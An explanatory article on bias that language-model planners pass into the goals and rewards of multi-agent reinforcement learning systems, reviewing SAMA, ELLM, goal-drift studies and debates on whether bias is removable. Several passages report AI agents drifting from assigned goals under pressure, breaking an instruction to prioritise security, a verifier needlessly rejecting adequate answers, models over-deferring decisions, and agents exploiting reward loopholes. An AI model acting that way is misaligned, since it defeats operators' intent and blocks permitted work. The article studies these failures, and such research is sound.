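# Bias carried from language models into the goals of multi-agent systems

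## How do language models set goals for groups of agents?

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in the same environment and affect one another's results. An agent, such as a program, robot or vehicle, observes its surroundings and acts towards a goal. Examples of multi-agent systems include warehouse robots that share aisles and the traffic signals of a city district. For a long time, engineers wrote the agents' goals by hand. In the 2020s, researchers began to use language models to set them. Developers train these models on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, and usually train them further to follow instructions. A language model that sets goals for agents is a planner. It proposes a goal for the team, splits it into subgoals and assigns each subgoal to an agent to carry out.

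Language models learn some of people's prejudices and habits from the human-written text they are trained on. If these affect the goals that a model sets as planner, the goals have an inherited bias, meaning a systematic skew that comes from the model's training and that the task does not justify. How much this bias affects the agents' movements depends on how the system turns the planner's output into those movements.

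### Learning from one shared reward

Agents of this kind usually learn their skills through reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action using a rule called its policy, and the environment returns a number called the reward. Training runs the agent through many attempts, or episodes, and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The agent gets no other feedback, such as labels marking individual actions right or wrong.

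In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn side by side, often for a common reward. *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard setup. Each agent i sees only a local part of the environment's state s, the observation o^i, and picks an action a^i. The agents' combined actions, a, move the environment to a new state and produce a single reward, r = R(s, a), which the whole team shares.

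Training is harder when the reward is sparse, meaning zero almost all the time. In MiniRTS, a small real-time strategy game that Li and colleagues use, the team gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The newer planner-and-executor system in *Multi²* (2026) has the same difficulty in a text simulation of household tasks, where the reward is 1 if the whole task succeeds and 0 otherwise. Training then has to establish which actions earned the reward, a problem known as credit assignment. This is hard because the decisive action may lie hundreds of steps back and because the whole team shares one reward. *LLM-Guided Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a single agent's reward reflects its own actions, whereas a team reward mixes the effects of everyone's actions. A robot that stood idle while its partner did the work gets the same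 reward as the partner, so training strengthens the idling too.

Su, Sun and Yu (2026) note in *The End of Reward Engineering* that *n* agents with *a* possible actions each have *a*^*n* joint actions at every step. With six actions each, two agents have 36 joint actions and ten agents have about 60 million. Random trial and error may therefore never find the sequence that earns a reward.

Subgoals can divide a task into stages and each stage into a part for every agent, so that an agent can earn a reward soon after finishing its own part. *Multi²* adds a subgoal reward of this kind to train the executor and leaves the task reward unchanged. When people write such rewards by hand, agents may exploit loopholes. Su and colleagues imagine furniture-assembling robots that get points for picking up a screw, and so pick up and drop the same screw repeatedly. Methods that learn subgoals from scratch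 need a great deal of training data and, according to Li and colleagues, produce many subgoals with little relevance to the task. Li and colleagues instead asked a language model for subgoals, because text already contains common knowledge, such as that ingredients need preparing before anyone can cook them. In this design, the language model therefore also determines what the agents earn reward for.

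### SAMA, from manual to replanning

Li and colleagues called their system SAMA, short for "Semantically Aligned task decomposition in MARL" (multi-agent reinforcement learning). It ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, and Li, Qiao and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed version under a new name in *Multi-Agent Credit Assignment with Pretrained Language Models*. SAMA is still worth examining because a language model does nearly everything in it except move the agents, and because the appendices reproduce the prompts.

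A language model needs text, but most simulated environments supply grids and numbers, so SAMA starts by producing a manual. It uses the LaTeX source of research papers that describe the game, such as four papers for the cooking game Overcooked. The program splits the papers into paragraphs, asks the language model whether each one would help a player succeed, and keeps those that get a yes. It then prompts the model for the game's objectives and actions, and the model merges the answers into a short task manual, z. The model also uses the game's code to translate the current state into a plain sentence, for example that both cooking stations are busy and one plate is on the bar.

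In each planning round k, the model receives the manual, the translated state, and a list of the objects that an agent can handle, which it has already extracted from the manual. Extracting this list narrows the range of goals, and performance dropped markedly without it. The model then outputs a goal for the whole team, g_k, and breaks it into one subgoal per agent, g_k^1 to g_k^N. A separate prompt matches subgoals to agents one to one, based on where each agent is and what it is doing.

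The language model then plays no part until the round ends. Each agent acts through a goal-conditioned policy, a learned rule that takes the current subgoal as one of its inputs. Li and colleagues write it as π(a | o, z, g), the probability of action a given the agent's observation o, the manual z and the subgoal g. Agent i at time t_k samples its action from π(a_{t_k}^i | o_{t_k}^i, z, g_k^i). The policy includes the subgoal so that an agent in the same place with the same view will act differently under different subgoals.

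The policy has to learn what the subgoals mean, but querying a language model throughout training would be slow and expensive. SAMA therefore has the model generate a varied set of game states and subgoals for them in advance, then remove duplicate subgoals. For each remaining subgoal, the same model writes a short Python function that checks the game state and returns 1 if the agent has achieved the subgoal and 0 if not. These values are the reward in training.

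The model's reward functions did about as well as functions written by people in MiniRTS and slightly worse in Overcooked. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of subgoal. Counting buildings is easy, while checking that somebody has just delivered an onion requires comparing the number of onions now with the number before. For example, one printed fragment, for the subgoal of placing one onion on the cooking station, returns 1 if the ingredient is valid and the station is not full. If that is the whole function, it checks only that an onion could go there, so an agent could collect the reward without carrying anything.

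When a round ends, the planner moves on if the same functions return 1 for every agent's subgoal. If any returns 0, a prompt tells the model to act as an inspector, find the fault in either the goal and its decomposition or the allocation, and produce a replacement that differs from what failed. To try again, SAMA resets the game and replays the logged subgoals up to the point of failure, at most three times. Li and colleagues leave these retries out of the performance figures, which is reasonable for a game that can be reset, but a street or a running data centre can't be. The inspection also happens only when agents fail to complete a subgoal, so it misses a lopsided subgoal that they do complete.

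### One round in the kitchen

In Overcooked, two chefs make onion soup and deliver it, and each delivery earns the team 20 points. In the Forced Coordination layout, a wall separates them. Chef A's room has the onions and plates, and Chef B's has two cooking stations and the serving counter. They can pass things over a bar between the rooms. A soup takes three onions, and a chef can carry one at a time.

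Suppose that there are no onions on the stations or the bar. (The case comes from the worked example that Li and colleagues put into the planner's prompt.) The goal g_k is to make onion soup. That requires three onions at a station, all of them are in A's room, and B can do nothing useful until one reaches the bar. The decomposition is therefore:

- g_k^1: take an onion from the store and carry it to the bar;
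- g_k^2: go to the bar and wait.

Only Chef A can reach the store, so A gets g_k^1 and B gets g_k^2. A's policy, conditioned on g_k^1, steers A to the onions and then to the bar. B's policy, conditioned on g_k^2, steers B to the bar and keeps B there. Both completion tests return 1. In round k + 1 an onion is on the bar, and the planner can have B take it to the station while A fetches the next one. The team gets the 20 points only after several more rounds, once the soup is on the counter, but in training the agents also get a reward for each subgoal they finish.

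The prompts also include an example of a failed decomposition, in which the second subgoal is to carry an onion from the bar to the station. Both chefs start at the same time, so the bar is still empty and chef B cannot carry out the subgoal. Because the goal was sound, the inspector prompt attributes the failure to the decomposition and calls for new subgoals.

In this kitchen, the wall determines what each chef does. In Cramped Room, another of the five layouts, both chefs share one small space, and either could fetch or wait. The task doesn't determine who does which, so the planner's habits can influence how it assigns the roles.

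### What SAMA achieved and what its authors wrote about bias

Across the five layouts, with ten random seeds each, SAMA came close to the best existing methods and sometimes beat them, using between a tenth and a fifth of the training samples. In MiniRTS, it nearly matched a system that takes its instructions from a script with knowledge of the enemy's units. When Li and colleagues replaced a growing share of the planner's subgoals with random ones, rewards and win rates fell, which they took as proof that the agents follow their instructions. Such agents would presumably carry out biased subgoals as reliably as sensible ones.

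The language model's advantage is common sense, so it loses that advantage on tasks where common sense doesn't help. SAMA failed on a two-agent version of FrozenLake, a grid with holes in the ice where the agents observe only coordinates, and so did the two other language-model planners in the comparison. Li and colleagues also note that results depend on the prompt, that the model makes mistakes where it lacks specialist knowledge, and that repeatedly querying a large model can take too much time and money.

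The SAMA paper discusses bias in one paragraph at the end of its appendices. It says that language models are highly susceptible to harmful social prejudices and stereotypes, and that anyone who uses them to generate, decompose and allocate goals, as SAMA does, must understand and counteract the harm that could follow. It stresses that its own work stays in simulation, and calls for more rigorous study if such systems are to learn in open-ended real-world settings such as autonomous driving, multi-agent pathfinding and cloud computing. Crediting earlier work, it suggests some possible safeguards: screening the model's output before it becomes a subgoal, adding prompt instructions about what kinds of goals to generate, and using only a "closed-form" SAMA with tightly confined goals and subgoals.

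Li and colleagues did not measure bias, give an example of a biased goal or explain how a stereotype could affect a car or a server. Their experiments could not have revealed a social bias, because neither game includes anyone whose gender, age or ethnicity is available to the planner. They did not test their proposed safeguards either. The screening looks for defamatory content, so it would miss an unfair allocation that is politely worded. They do not describe the closed-form variant anywhere else in the paper, although the MiniRTS prompt, which makes the model fill in templates such as "build [number] [unit name]", comes near it. Their paragraph on bias is good evidence that people who built such a planner saw a risk, but it does not indicate how large that risk is.

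### Planners that leave and planners that stay

A language model can guide a team of agents during training or at run time. A training-time planner influences what the agents learn and is not used after training, while a run-time planner sets goals as the system operates. In Overcooked, SAMA uses the model in both ways, first to supply subgoals and rewards for training and then to plan during play. In MiniRTS, the agents learned to follow scripted instructions, and the language model gave the instructions only in the test games.

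*MAESTRO* (Wu, 2025) uses a language model to shape agents' goals during training. Wu trained signal controllers for 16 intersections in a simulation of Hangzhou. GPT-4o-mini wrote the traffic scenarios on which the controllers practised and filled in the numbers in a reward template, such as how heavily to weigh delay against queue length or switching the lights. Training used this reward, with a weight between 0.18 and 0.38, alongside the simulator's own. A further term pulled the controllers towards actions the model favoured and gradually weakened to zero at episode 200. The finished controllers make no calls to a language model.

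The gains were modest. Average return was 158.87 with the model-written reward, compared with 157.04 for a version that used the same kind of scenarios without it. The spread between runs also fell by more than half, but both results come from only four seeds. Neither version reached 165, which Wu gives as the average return of a competent controller with fixed timings, though the traffic may not have been equally difficult.

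Speed and cost are the main reasons to use a language model planner only during training. Su and colleagues put a single GPT-4 call at one to ten seconds, against microseconds for evaluating a simple reward function. Newer models have changed the figures, but a signal controller or a braking car still cannot wait long for a language model to reason. Leaving the model out after training makes agents less flexible. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) points out that a game character trained this way has no mechanism for responding to a particular opponent. In *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation*, Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2026) review work up to August 2026 and conclude that, for factories, conventional multi-agent learning generally suits frequent, decentralised coordination better, while language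 models are promising for slower jobs such as supervisory planning and drafting rewards.

Whether a language model sets goals at run time or during training affects what people can inspect for bias. A run-time planner issues its goals as text, so a person or a program can read each one before the agents act, although new ones keep coming. With a training-time planner, people can inspect the scenarios and reward weights before training. Afterwards, their influence is in the policy's parameters, mixed with everything else the agents learned, and can't be read as text.

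*Language-Guided Multi-Agent Learning in Simulations* (Li, 2025; a different Li from SAMA's lead author) describes LLM-MARL, a system that keeps the planner involved at both times. A coordinator, GPT-3.5, receives a summary of the game and the team's task and returns one subgoal per agent. In a football simulation with the task "defend and counterattack", one player holds the defensive line, another keeps to midfield and a third presses forward. The training objective is L_total = L_RL + λ_g · L_subgoal. L_RL trains the agents to earn reward in the usual way. L_subgoal is a penalty that grows as an agent's choices depart from the action the language model recommends, and λ_g sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty can therefore push an agent towards the recommended action even where the game's own reward gives no reason to take it.

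In three-a-side football, LLM-MARL won 81.2% of games, against 69.4% for MAPPO, a standard learning method with no language model. Without the subgoals it won 68.1%, so most of its lead seems to depend on them. A small gating network learned when querying the language model was worthwhile, which cut the number of queries by 43% with no loss of performance. The planner sometimes lagged behind the game, and during fast counterattacks the players hesitated, still committed to outdated subgoals. These results come from a single-author preprint that used three random seeds, and Li does not discuss bias.

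By 2026 the same division of work appears in robotics as well as games. *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026) describes layers of language models that take a task in ordinary language, split it into subtasks and pass these down. The models in the bottom layer translate each subtask into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and a classical planning program computes steps for the robots to execute. This program fills the role that learned policies have in SAMA. It finds steps that reach the goal as written, but it does not check whether the right robot received the right goal.

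In commercial software agents, language models similarly both assign the work and carry it out. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field as of May 2026, covers Kimi Agent Swarm, whose developers use reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator to assign work to other agents. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also start agents in parallel, but the survey found no public information on whether reinforcement learning shaped how they delegate. Without that information, it is harder to trace a bias to its source, because a planner trained by reinforcement learning may owe its habits of delegation to the reward as much as to the text it learned from.

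## What counts as a bias in a generated goal, and how does it reach behaviour?

Calling a planner's goals biased implies that they depart from some standard. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" neutrally, for any deviation from a standard, and point out that a system can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Their example is a self-driving car that learns only from driving in Pittsburgh but is intended for use throughout the United States. It may match Pittsburgh's driving habits perfectly and still drive very differently from the norm in the country as a whole.

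A planner's bias is judged by comparing distributions of goals, because a language model usually samples its output and so can produce different goals in the same situation c. Let q(g | c) be the probability that the planner outputs goal g in situation c, and p(g | c) the probability that g should have under some reference. An inherited bias is a departure of q from p that keeps the same direction over many rounds and comes from the model's training rather than the task.

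Bias in a goal is measured against a reference, which could be equal treatment, measured need or the operator's intent. A planner that sends a repair crew to zone A in 60% of rounds and to zone B in 40% favours A by the standard of equal treatment. If 60% of the faults occur in A, the same split matches measured need. If the operator asked for 70% in A because the hospital is there, the planner favours B relative to the operator's intent. The planner's output is identical in all three cases, so the output alone can't settle whether it is biased.

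The standards used to judge bias can also conflict. Danks and London describe a healthcare allocation algorithm that could preserve an unjust state of affairs if it were trained on data that accurately describe the present population. Developers might therefore deliberately train it on data that depart from the facts, introducing a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. They can't determine by measurement which standard should take priority.

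The linguist Philip Resnik (2025) gives a more formal definition in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, based on the idea that a biased system's output depends too little on its input. He defines bias as B = 1 / D(P(o | a) ‖ P(o)), where P(o | a) is the distribution of outputs o given an input a, and P(o) is the distribution when the input is ignored. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A planner that splits its rounds 60:40 whatever the fault reports contain therefore has infinite bias.

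Resnik measures harmful bias by comparing the outputs from the full input with the outputs from an input without the information that should not matter, such as a person's ethnicity. His printed formula again uses the inverse of the divergence, which seems to be a mistake, because harmful bias would then shrink as the forbidden information made more difference. The divergence itself fits his description better. A swap test estimates something close to this divergence by changing one irrelevant detail and checking whether the goal changes.

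### Social bias, cognitive bias and default preferences

A social bias depends on a person's group, such as gender, ethnicity, age or disability. A planner would have one if it gave repair requests lower priority when the residents' names suggested a particular ethnicity. The usual baseline for judging this kind of bias is equal treatment.

Cognitive biases are errors of judgement like those that psychologists study in people. One is anchoring, or staying too close to the first number or proposal considered. Another is position bias, a preference for an option because of its place in a list. *One Bias After Another* (2026) identifies position bias in the reward models that developers use to train language models. Knowing the right answer doesn't always prevent such errors. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a language model that could work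 out that the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move equally often, yet favoured rock, a preference that an opponent could exploit.

A default preference is a tendency to choose some kinds of goal over others when the instructions leave room. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of decisions in which a business goal conflicts with a rule, found large differences between models even when the scenario put no pressure on them. People followed the rule in 71.8% of cases, and GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and gpt-oss did so about as often. Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 broke it in 68% to 76% of cases, and GPT-4.1-mini passed the decision to somebody else in 79.8%. A planner that behaved like GPT-4.1-mini might keep telling robots to wait for confirmation. Whether this is excessive depends on the reference again, because an operator of dangerous machinery might want it. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026)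 report in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* that models also differ from people when they choose goals for themselves.

Social bias is the only kind that has to involve people. A planner for warehouse robots that never receives a name as input can still anchor on a number or produce overly cautious plans, and a test that swaps names would detect neither problem.

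### Four things that resemble a bias

In *HEAL*, a study of household robots, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) count a planner's output as a hallucination if it mentions an object or state that the scene description doesn't support. For example, a planner told to put knives in a dishwasher may include the dishwasher in the goal even when the scene doesn't have one. A biased goal can easily fall outside this definition, since zone A exists and the crew can go there.

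Bias and hallucination overlap in one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, which replaced the names of objects with synonyms. If the scene listed a "washer", the model might still write "washing machine", which counted as a hallucination even though the machine was there. With the synonyms, 17.0% of the objects that Llama 3 8B mentioned were classed as hallucinations, compared with 3.7% for the original prompts. The researchers think the cause is probably language models' tendency to vary their phrasing, which would make the error a systematic habit from training as well as a hallucination.

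Unlike bias, random error has no consistent direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into bias² + variance. On a multiple-choice question, bias is the tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is the tendency to answer inconsistently. Over a thousand rounds, a planner that wavers randomly between two zones serves both about equally, while a small bias toward one zone adds up. Distinguishing bias from variance takes repeated samples, and Hägele and colleagues generally used at least 30 per question. They also found that errors became more inconsistent the longer models reasoned or acted, so a planner's failures on long tasks may be random more often than biased.

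Even with repeated runs, noise can look like bias. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents treat demographic groups differently, describes a mistake in an earlier draft of the paper. The draft compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs, found a ratio of about 2.4, and concluded that the disparity was substantial. But with normally distributed noise and no bias, the expected ratio is about 2.25, because the gap between the highest and lowest of six noisy numbers is usually larger than the gap between two.

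When a task is badly specified, the planner has to guess what the operator left out. If the operator asks only for good service in both zones, and the planner always starts with A, the fault might lie with the instruction. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that models often respond consistently to vague instructions. On 50.3% to 73.0% of underspecified programming tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, all ten of a model's programs behaved identically. In these cases, the gap in the instructions and the model's default preference together produce the result. A practical test is to state the missing requirement and see whether the preference for A goes away. If it does, a better prompt is enough. But operators can't state every requirement, and *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that putting all the requirements into one prompt made performance worse. It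 also found that models' guesses about unstated requirements were inconsistent and more likely to fail after a model update.

Goal drift is a departure from the assigned goal that develops as an agent works. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated share portfolio with a goal such as minimising emissions, while emails and news articles pushed them towards profit. The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in an undisturbed baseline run, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. An inherited bias can be present from the first step, so it can affect both runs, and the subtraction then cancels it. An agent that invests 60% in line with its goal in both runs scores zero, even if the operator wanted 100%.

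Drift can also have causes unrelated to training data. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that most newer models kept to their goal under the same pressure, but several began to drift when they took over from a weaker model and saw the transcript of its drift. An agent in a team can also put its own role ahead of the shared goal. For example, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a verifier that keeps rejecting answers that are already good enough.

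The difficult case is drift towards something the model already favours. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row with an instruction to put one value above another, and placed arguments for the opposite in the code comments. When the instruction put efficiency above security, GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose to 100% by the ninth task, an increase that a test of the first task alone would have missed. When the instruction put security first, the model largely complied. The violations increased over time, as they do in drift, but a preference from training seems to have set the direction.

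### From the planner to the agents

When a planner supplies the goals for training, as in SAMA, it influences what the agents get good at. A goal-conditioned policy improves on the subgoals it practises, so agents may handle rarely proposed subgoals badly. That weakness stays in the policy even if somebody later balances the goals.

Bias can also reach behaviour through rewards, because a planner that writes reward functions can bias what they count or how heavily they count it. The closest measurements come from reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training and are usually built from another language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models by having each score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built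 on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while models built on Gemma gave relatively higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love".

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical human preference data. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training, but with about 77,000 preference pairs it stopped narrowing a third of the way through. Mitigating it took about 100,000 pairs, and even then a gap remained between Qwen and the other two. This is good evidence that a reward model can inherit values from the language model it is built on. However, the evidence concerns single words, and the researchers did not use the scores to train a robot or a traffic signal.

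At run time, bias in a goal reaches behaviour directly because the agents pursue whatever goals the planner issues. In the household simulation of *Multi²*, bad subgoals accounted for only 2 of 54 failed episodes on familiar kinds of task and 4 of 68 on unfamiliar ones. Most failures came from the executor. This suggests that the planner is competent, but a count of failures, like SAMA's inspection, misses any lopsided goal that the agents complete.

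Finally, the results of the agents' work can return to the planner, in its prompt or as training data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this kind of loop mathematically, without language models. In its model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, records any crime found there, and chooses the next area at random in proportion to the records so far. If both areas have the same crime rate and start with n_A and n_B records, the long-run share of visits to A is a random draw from a Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution. The average of this distribution is the starting share, n_A / (n_A + n_B), so on average the visits don't correct the initial belief. If the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B eventually gets almost all the visits. Crime reports from residents, which arrive regardless of where the officer goes, weaken the effect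 but don't remove it.

### An invented example with two zones

In a hypothetical example, a crew of robots serves two zones that have equal need and always have jobs waiting. The planner picks zone A in 60% of rounds, in training and afterwards, so the crew gets more practice there and becomes better at A's jobs.

| | Zone A | Zone B | Ratio A:B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
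| Success rate | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Completed jobs per round | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1.8 |

The planner favours zone A over zone B by 1.5:1, but completed jobs favour A by 1.8:1 because the success rate is also higher there. If an auditor notices the 60:40 split and forces the planner to alternate, completed jobs become 0.45 per round in A and 0.375 in B. That ratio is still 1.2:1, and only more practice in B would remove the remaining gap. The size of this effect depends on how far skills carry over between zones. If jobs in A and B are just alike, practice in one zone helps in both, the success rates converge, and the ratio under the original 60:40 split stays at 1.5:1.

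Feedback could make the imbalance worse. If the planner treats completed jobs as a sign of demand and divides the next period's rounds in proportion to them, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.2 each time. After ten such updates, zone A would get about 90% of the rounds.

Whether learning from the task reward corrects the tilt depends on what the reward measures. If it counts completed jobs, the 60:40 split earns 0.84 per round, an even split earns 0.825, and always choosing A earns 0.90, so learning would strengthen the tilt. If it deducts points for each job's waiting time, and disproportionately more for long waits, learning would push the other way, because B's neglected jobs would incur large penalties. Even then, if only the crew's policy learns and the planner stays fixed, the crew gets better at its assigned jobs but the choice of zone doesn't change. If the choice can change, training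 still has to include enough visits to B for the system to learn that they increase the reward.

Correction can work when those conditions hold. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) started a single learning agent off with rules written by a language model, after deliberately spoiling some of them, such as the rules for finding a door or a box. The agent's reward depended on the task, and it was free to depart from the rules. In both the door and box cases, it eventually earned more than the spoiled rules did by themselves. The spoiled rules still slowed learning, and the box-finding ones slowed it most.

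### Is harmful bias inevitable?

Resnik argues that harmful bias can't be removed from language models as developers now design them. His first premise is that a language model is meant to approximate the probability distribution of human text, and that training rewards it for assigning high probability to what people wrote.

The second premise is that a model can't do this so well without capturing much of what lies behind the text, including grammar, everyday physics and stereotypes.

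Nothing in this training separates acceptable patterns from unacceptable ones. Resnik gives three statements about nurses: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word means. The second happens to be true and is harmless to use. The third is also statistically true, but guessing that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit would be wrong in many contexts. Resnik argues that all three are the same sort of fact to a model that learns from which words occur together.

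The education researcher Stephen Downes doubts the premise that models can't distinguish meaning from statistical pattern. His doubt is reasonable, because human text also contains much discussion of which generalisations are unfair, and models learn from that too. Resnik concedes that he has no proof, but replies that a model's ability to explain the distinction when asked isn't evidence that its other outputs respect it. He cites research in which models described African Americans positively but showed prejudice against their dialect. The rock-paper-scissors case has the same structure. Resnik's reply shows that a model may fail to apply the distinction, but not that it can't represent it.

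The last premise is that later training can't repair the damage. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. Resnik objects that the feedback comes from relatively few people, that norms change, and that this training keeps the model close to its original form so that it doesn't lose its abilities.

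The mathematics supports the last of these objections, up to a point. In the standard formulation, which Christian and colleagues set out, the ideal result of this training is π_new(g | c) ∝ π_old(g | c) · exp(β · r(c, g)), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly it counts. For the two zones, this means:

π_new(A) / π_new(B) = [π_old(A) / π_old(B)] · exp(β · (r_A − r_B))

If the reward is the same for both zones, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio stays at 1.5, so the bias remains. A reward that favours B cancels the bias when β · (r_B − r_A) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Developers can therefore use the reward to remove a bias that they can identify and measure, but a bias that nobody has noticed stays in place.

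Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*. They train reward models under explicit fairness constraints, prove that the fairness carries over from the reward to the trained model, and report much less bias with no loss of quality. Somebody still has to choose the groups and the definition of fairness. Resnik would presumably answer that harmful biases are too many and too changeable to list. He notes that in the 1930s people attached a stigma to wearing glasses. The results of Christian and colleagues partly support both sides. More preference data shrank the inherited gap between Llama and Gemma, but 100,000 pairs were not enough to close the gap between Qwen and either of them.

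Resnik limits his claim to general-purpose models that learn about the world only from huge, unselected collections of human text, and he accepts that the conclusion could change under other conditions. He also reports finding hardly any systematic studies of real-world harm from biased models, as opposed to laboratory demonstrations.

For planners, the biggest gap in the argument is between what a model has absorbed and what it outputs in a particular job. For example, a stereotype about nurses may not affect which robot a planner sends to fetch onions. The argument also doesn't cover some inherited biases, because they may not come from human text. Saebo and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain why some coding agents drifted towards privacy and security, and a planner's excessive caution could have the same origin.

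## Which goals do language models choose, and how do they divide them?

When rewards are sparse, developers often reward an agent for novelty, or reaching states it hasn't seen before. But many new states are useless. A household robot could keep finding new arrangements of the furniture without ever tidying up. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a language model's common sense instead. Language models learn from human text that people are more likely to want to drink water than to walk into lava, so their suggestions should steer an agent towards goals that people would find plausible.

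### How a suggestion becomes a reward

Du and colleagues called their system ELLM, for "Exploring with LLMs". They tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where the agent could combine verbs and nouns into 260 actions, many of them absurd, such as drinking a furnace. At each step, a program describes in words what the agent sees and carries, and a language model (Codex, an early OpenAI model for code) suggests what to do. A second language model converts each suggestion g and a caption c of the agent's latest action into lists of numbers, E(g) and E(c). The reward is the similarity between them:

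r = cos(E(c), E(g)) if this exceeds a threshold T, and r = 0 otherwise.

If the model makes several suggestions, the reward depends on the closest match. An agent gets a reward of about 1 for chopping a tree when the model has suggested "chop tree", and no reward for doing something unlike any suggestion.

ELLM agents unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode. Agents that sought novelty unlocked fewer than three, and an agent rewarded for every sensible goal unlocked about nine.

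The same formula passes the model's preferences on to the agent. In this phase of training the agent gets no reward from the game itself, so it is never rewarded for a goal the model doesn't suggest. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which an agent needs in order to mine stone, and Du and colleagues warn that such an omission can permanently keep an agent from learning a key skill. The prompt also had a large influence. Its two worked examples already contained six of the ten sensible goals that the agent ended up being rewarded for. When the researchers removed a rule that each goal is rewarded only once per episode, the agents repeated a few easy goals.

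Phrasing can affect what an agent learns. In one experiment, a model trained partly on people's descriptions captioned the agents' actions. People had described chopping grass by its result, collecting a sapling, so agents that chopped grass got no reward for the goal "chop grass". But they often got that reward when they chopped a tree.

ELLM also has a "closed-form" version, in which the model answers yes or no to each goal on a list instead of writing its own. The SAMA paper later used the term without explaining it. In a simulated house, the model judged whether each object belonged in each place. It accepted between 50% and 87.5% of the placements counted as correct, depending on the task, but Du and colleagues found some of its disagreements reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table. The correct placements came from a crowd of people, who probably disagreed among themselves.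 Judging listed goals therefore still involves a view of how a household should look.

A language model's judgement can enter the reward without changing what the agent should ultimately do. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, have the model score the agent's progress, Φ(s, g), in state s towards subgoal g, and add only the change in that score to the task reward:

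F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor just below 1. Over a long episode, the score added for the next state at each step is subtracted at the following step, leaving only the score of the initial state, which no action can change. A wrong score can slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. ELLM's reward lacks this guarantee because its rewards don't cancel across steps.

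The terms cancel only if the subgoal stays the same. When it changes, the printed formula scores the new state against the old subgoal, but the next step scores that state against the new subgoal, which leaves a remainder. Using the new subgoal in the first term would fix this. The guarantee also covers only rewards, so a planner that issues lopsided goals at run time would still send the agents to the wrong places.

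### What the model notices

In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) gave the language model a larger role, describing it as a "crude" model of human interests, biases and common sense. In their system, LMA3, GPT-3.5 proposes goals in a text-based kitchen, splits each into two to four subgoals that the agent has already mastered, and judges whether the agent succeeded. After every episode, it also lists up to ten interesting things the agent did, which become goals for later practice.

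LMA3 agents collected about 9,000 differently worded goals in 10,000 episodes. The complex goals were much less varied, since all involved preparing some kind of recipe. Colas and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the kitchen setting. The result shows how hard it is to separate a model's preference from the limits of its environment.

A test on 69 goals that the researchers had written gave a clearer sign of a preference. A hand-coded checker found about 98% of the goals in the action sequences that the agents had stored, although the agents had appeared to miss some of them. The agents had done these things, but the language model had described other parts of the episode.

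*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared 1,718 tasks that people and a GPT model invented. The model's tasks were less social, less physical and more abstract, yet raters found them more fun and more novel. People's approval of a planner's goals is therefore weak evidence that they would set similar goals themselves.

### Six potions

Molinaro and colleagues studied how players choose goals in a potion-brewing game. The game has six potions, each with a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. On each turn, the player picks a potion, then the ingredients, and learns whether the recipe was right. Some recipes build on others, so solving an easy one can help with a harder one. The player practices for 12 turns with assigned potions, then chooses potions freely for 144 turns. A surprise test then covers each potion four times, along with two new potions whose recipes the player could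 work out from the others.

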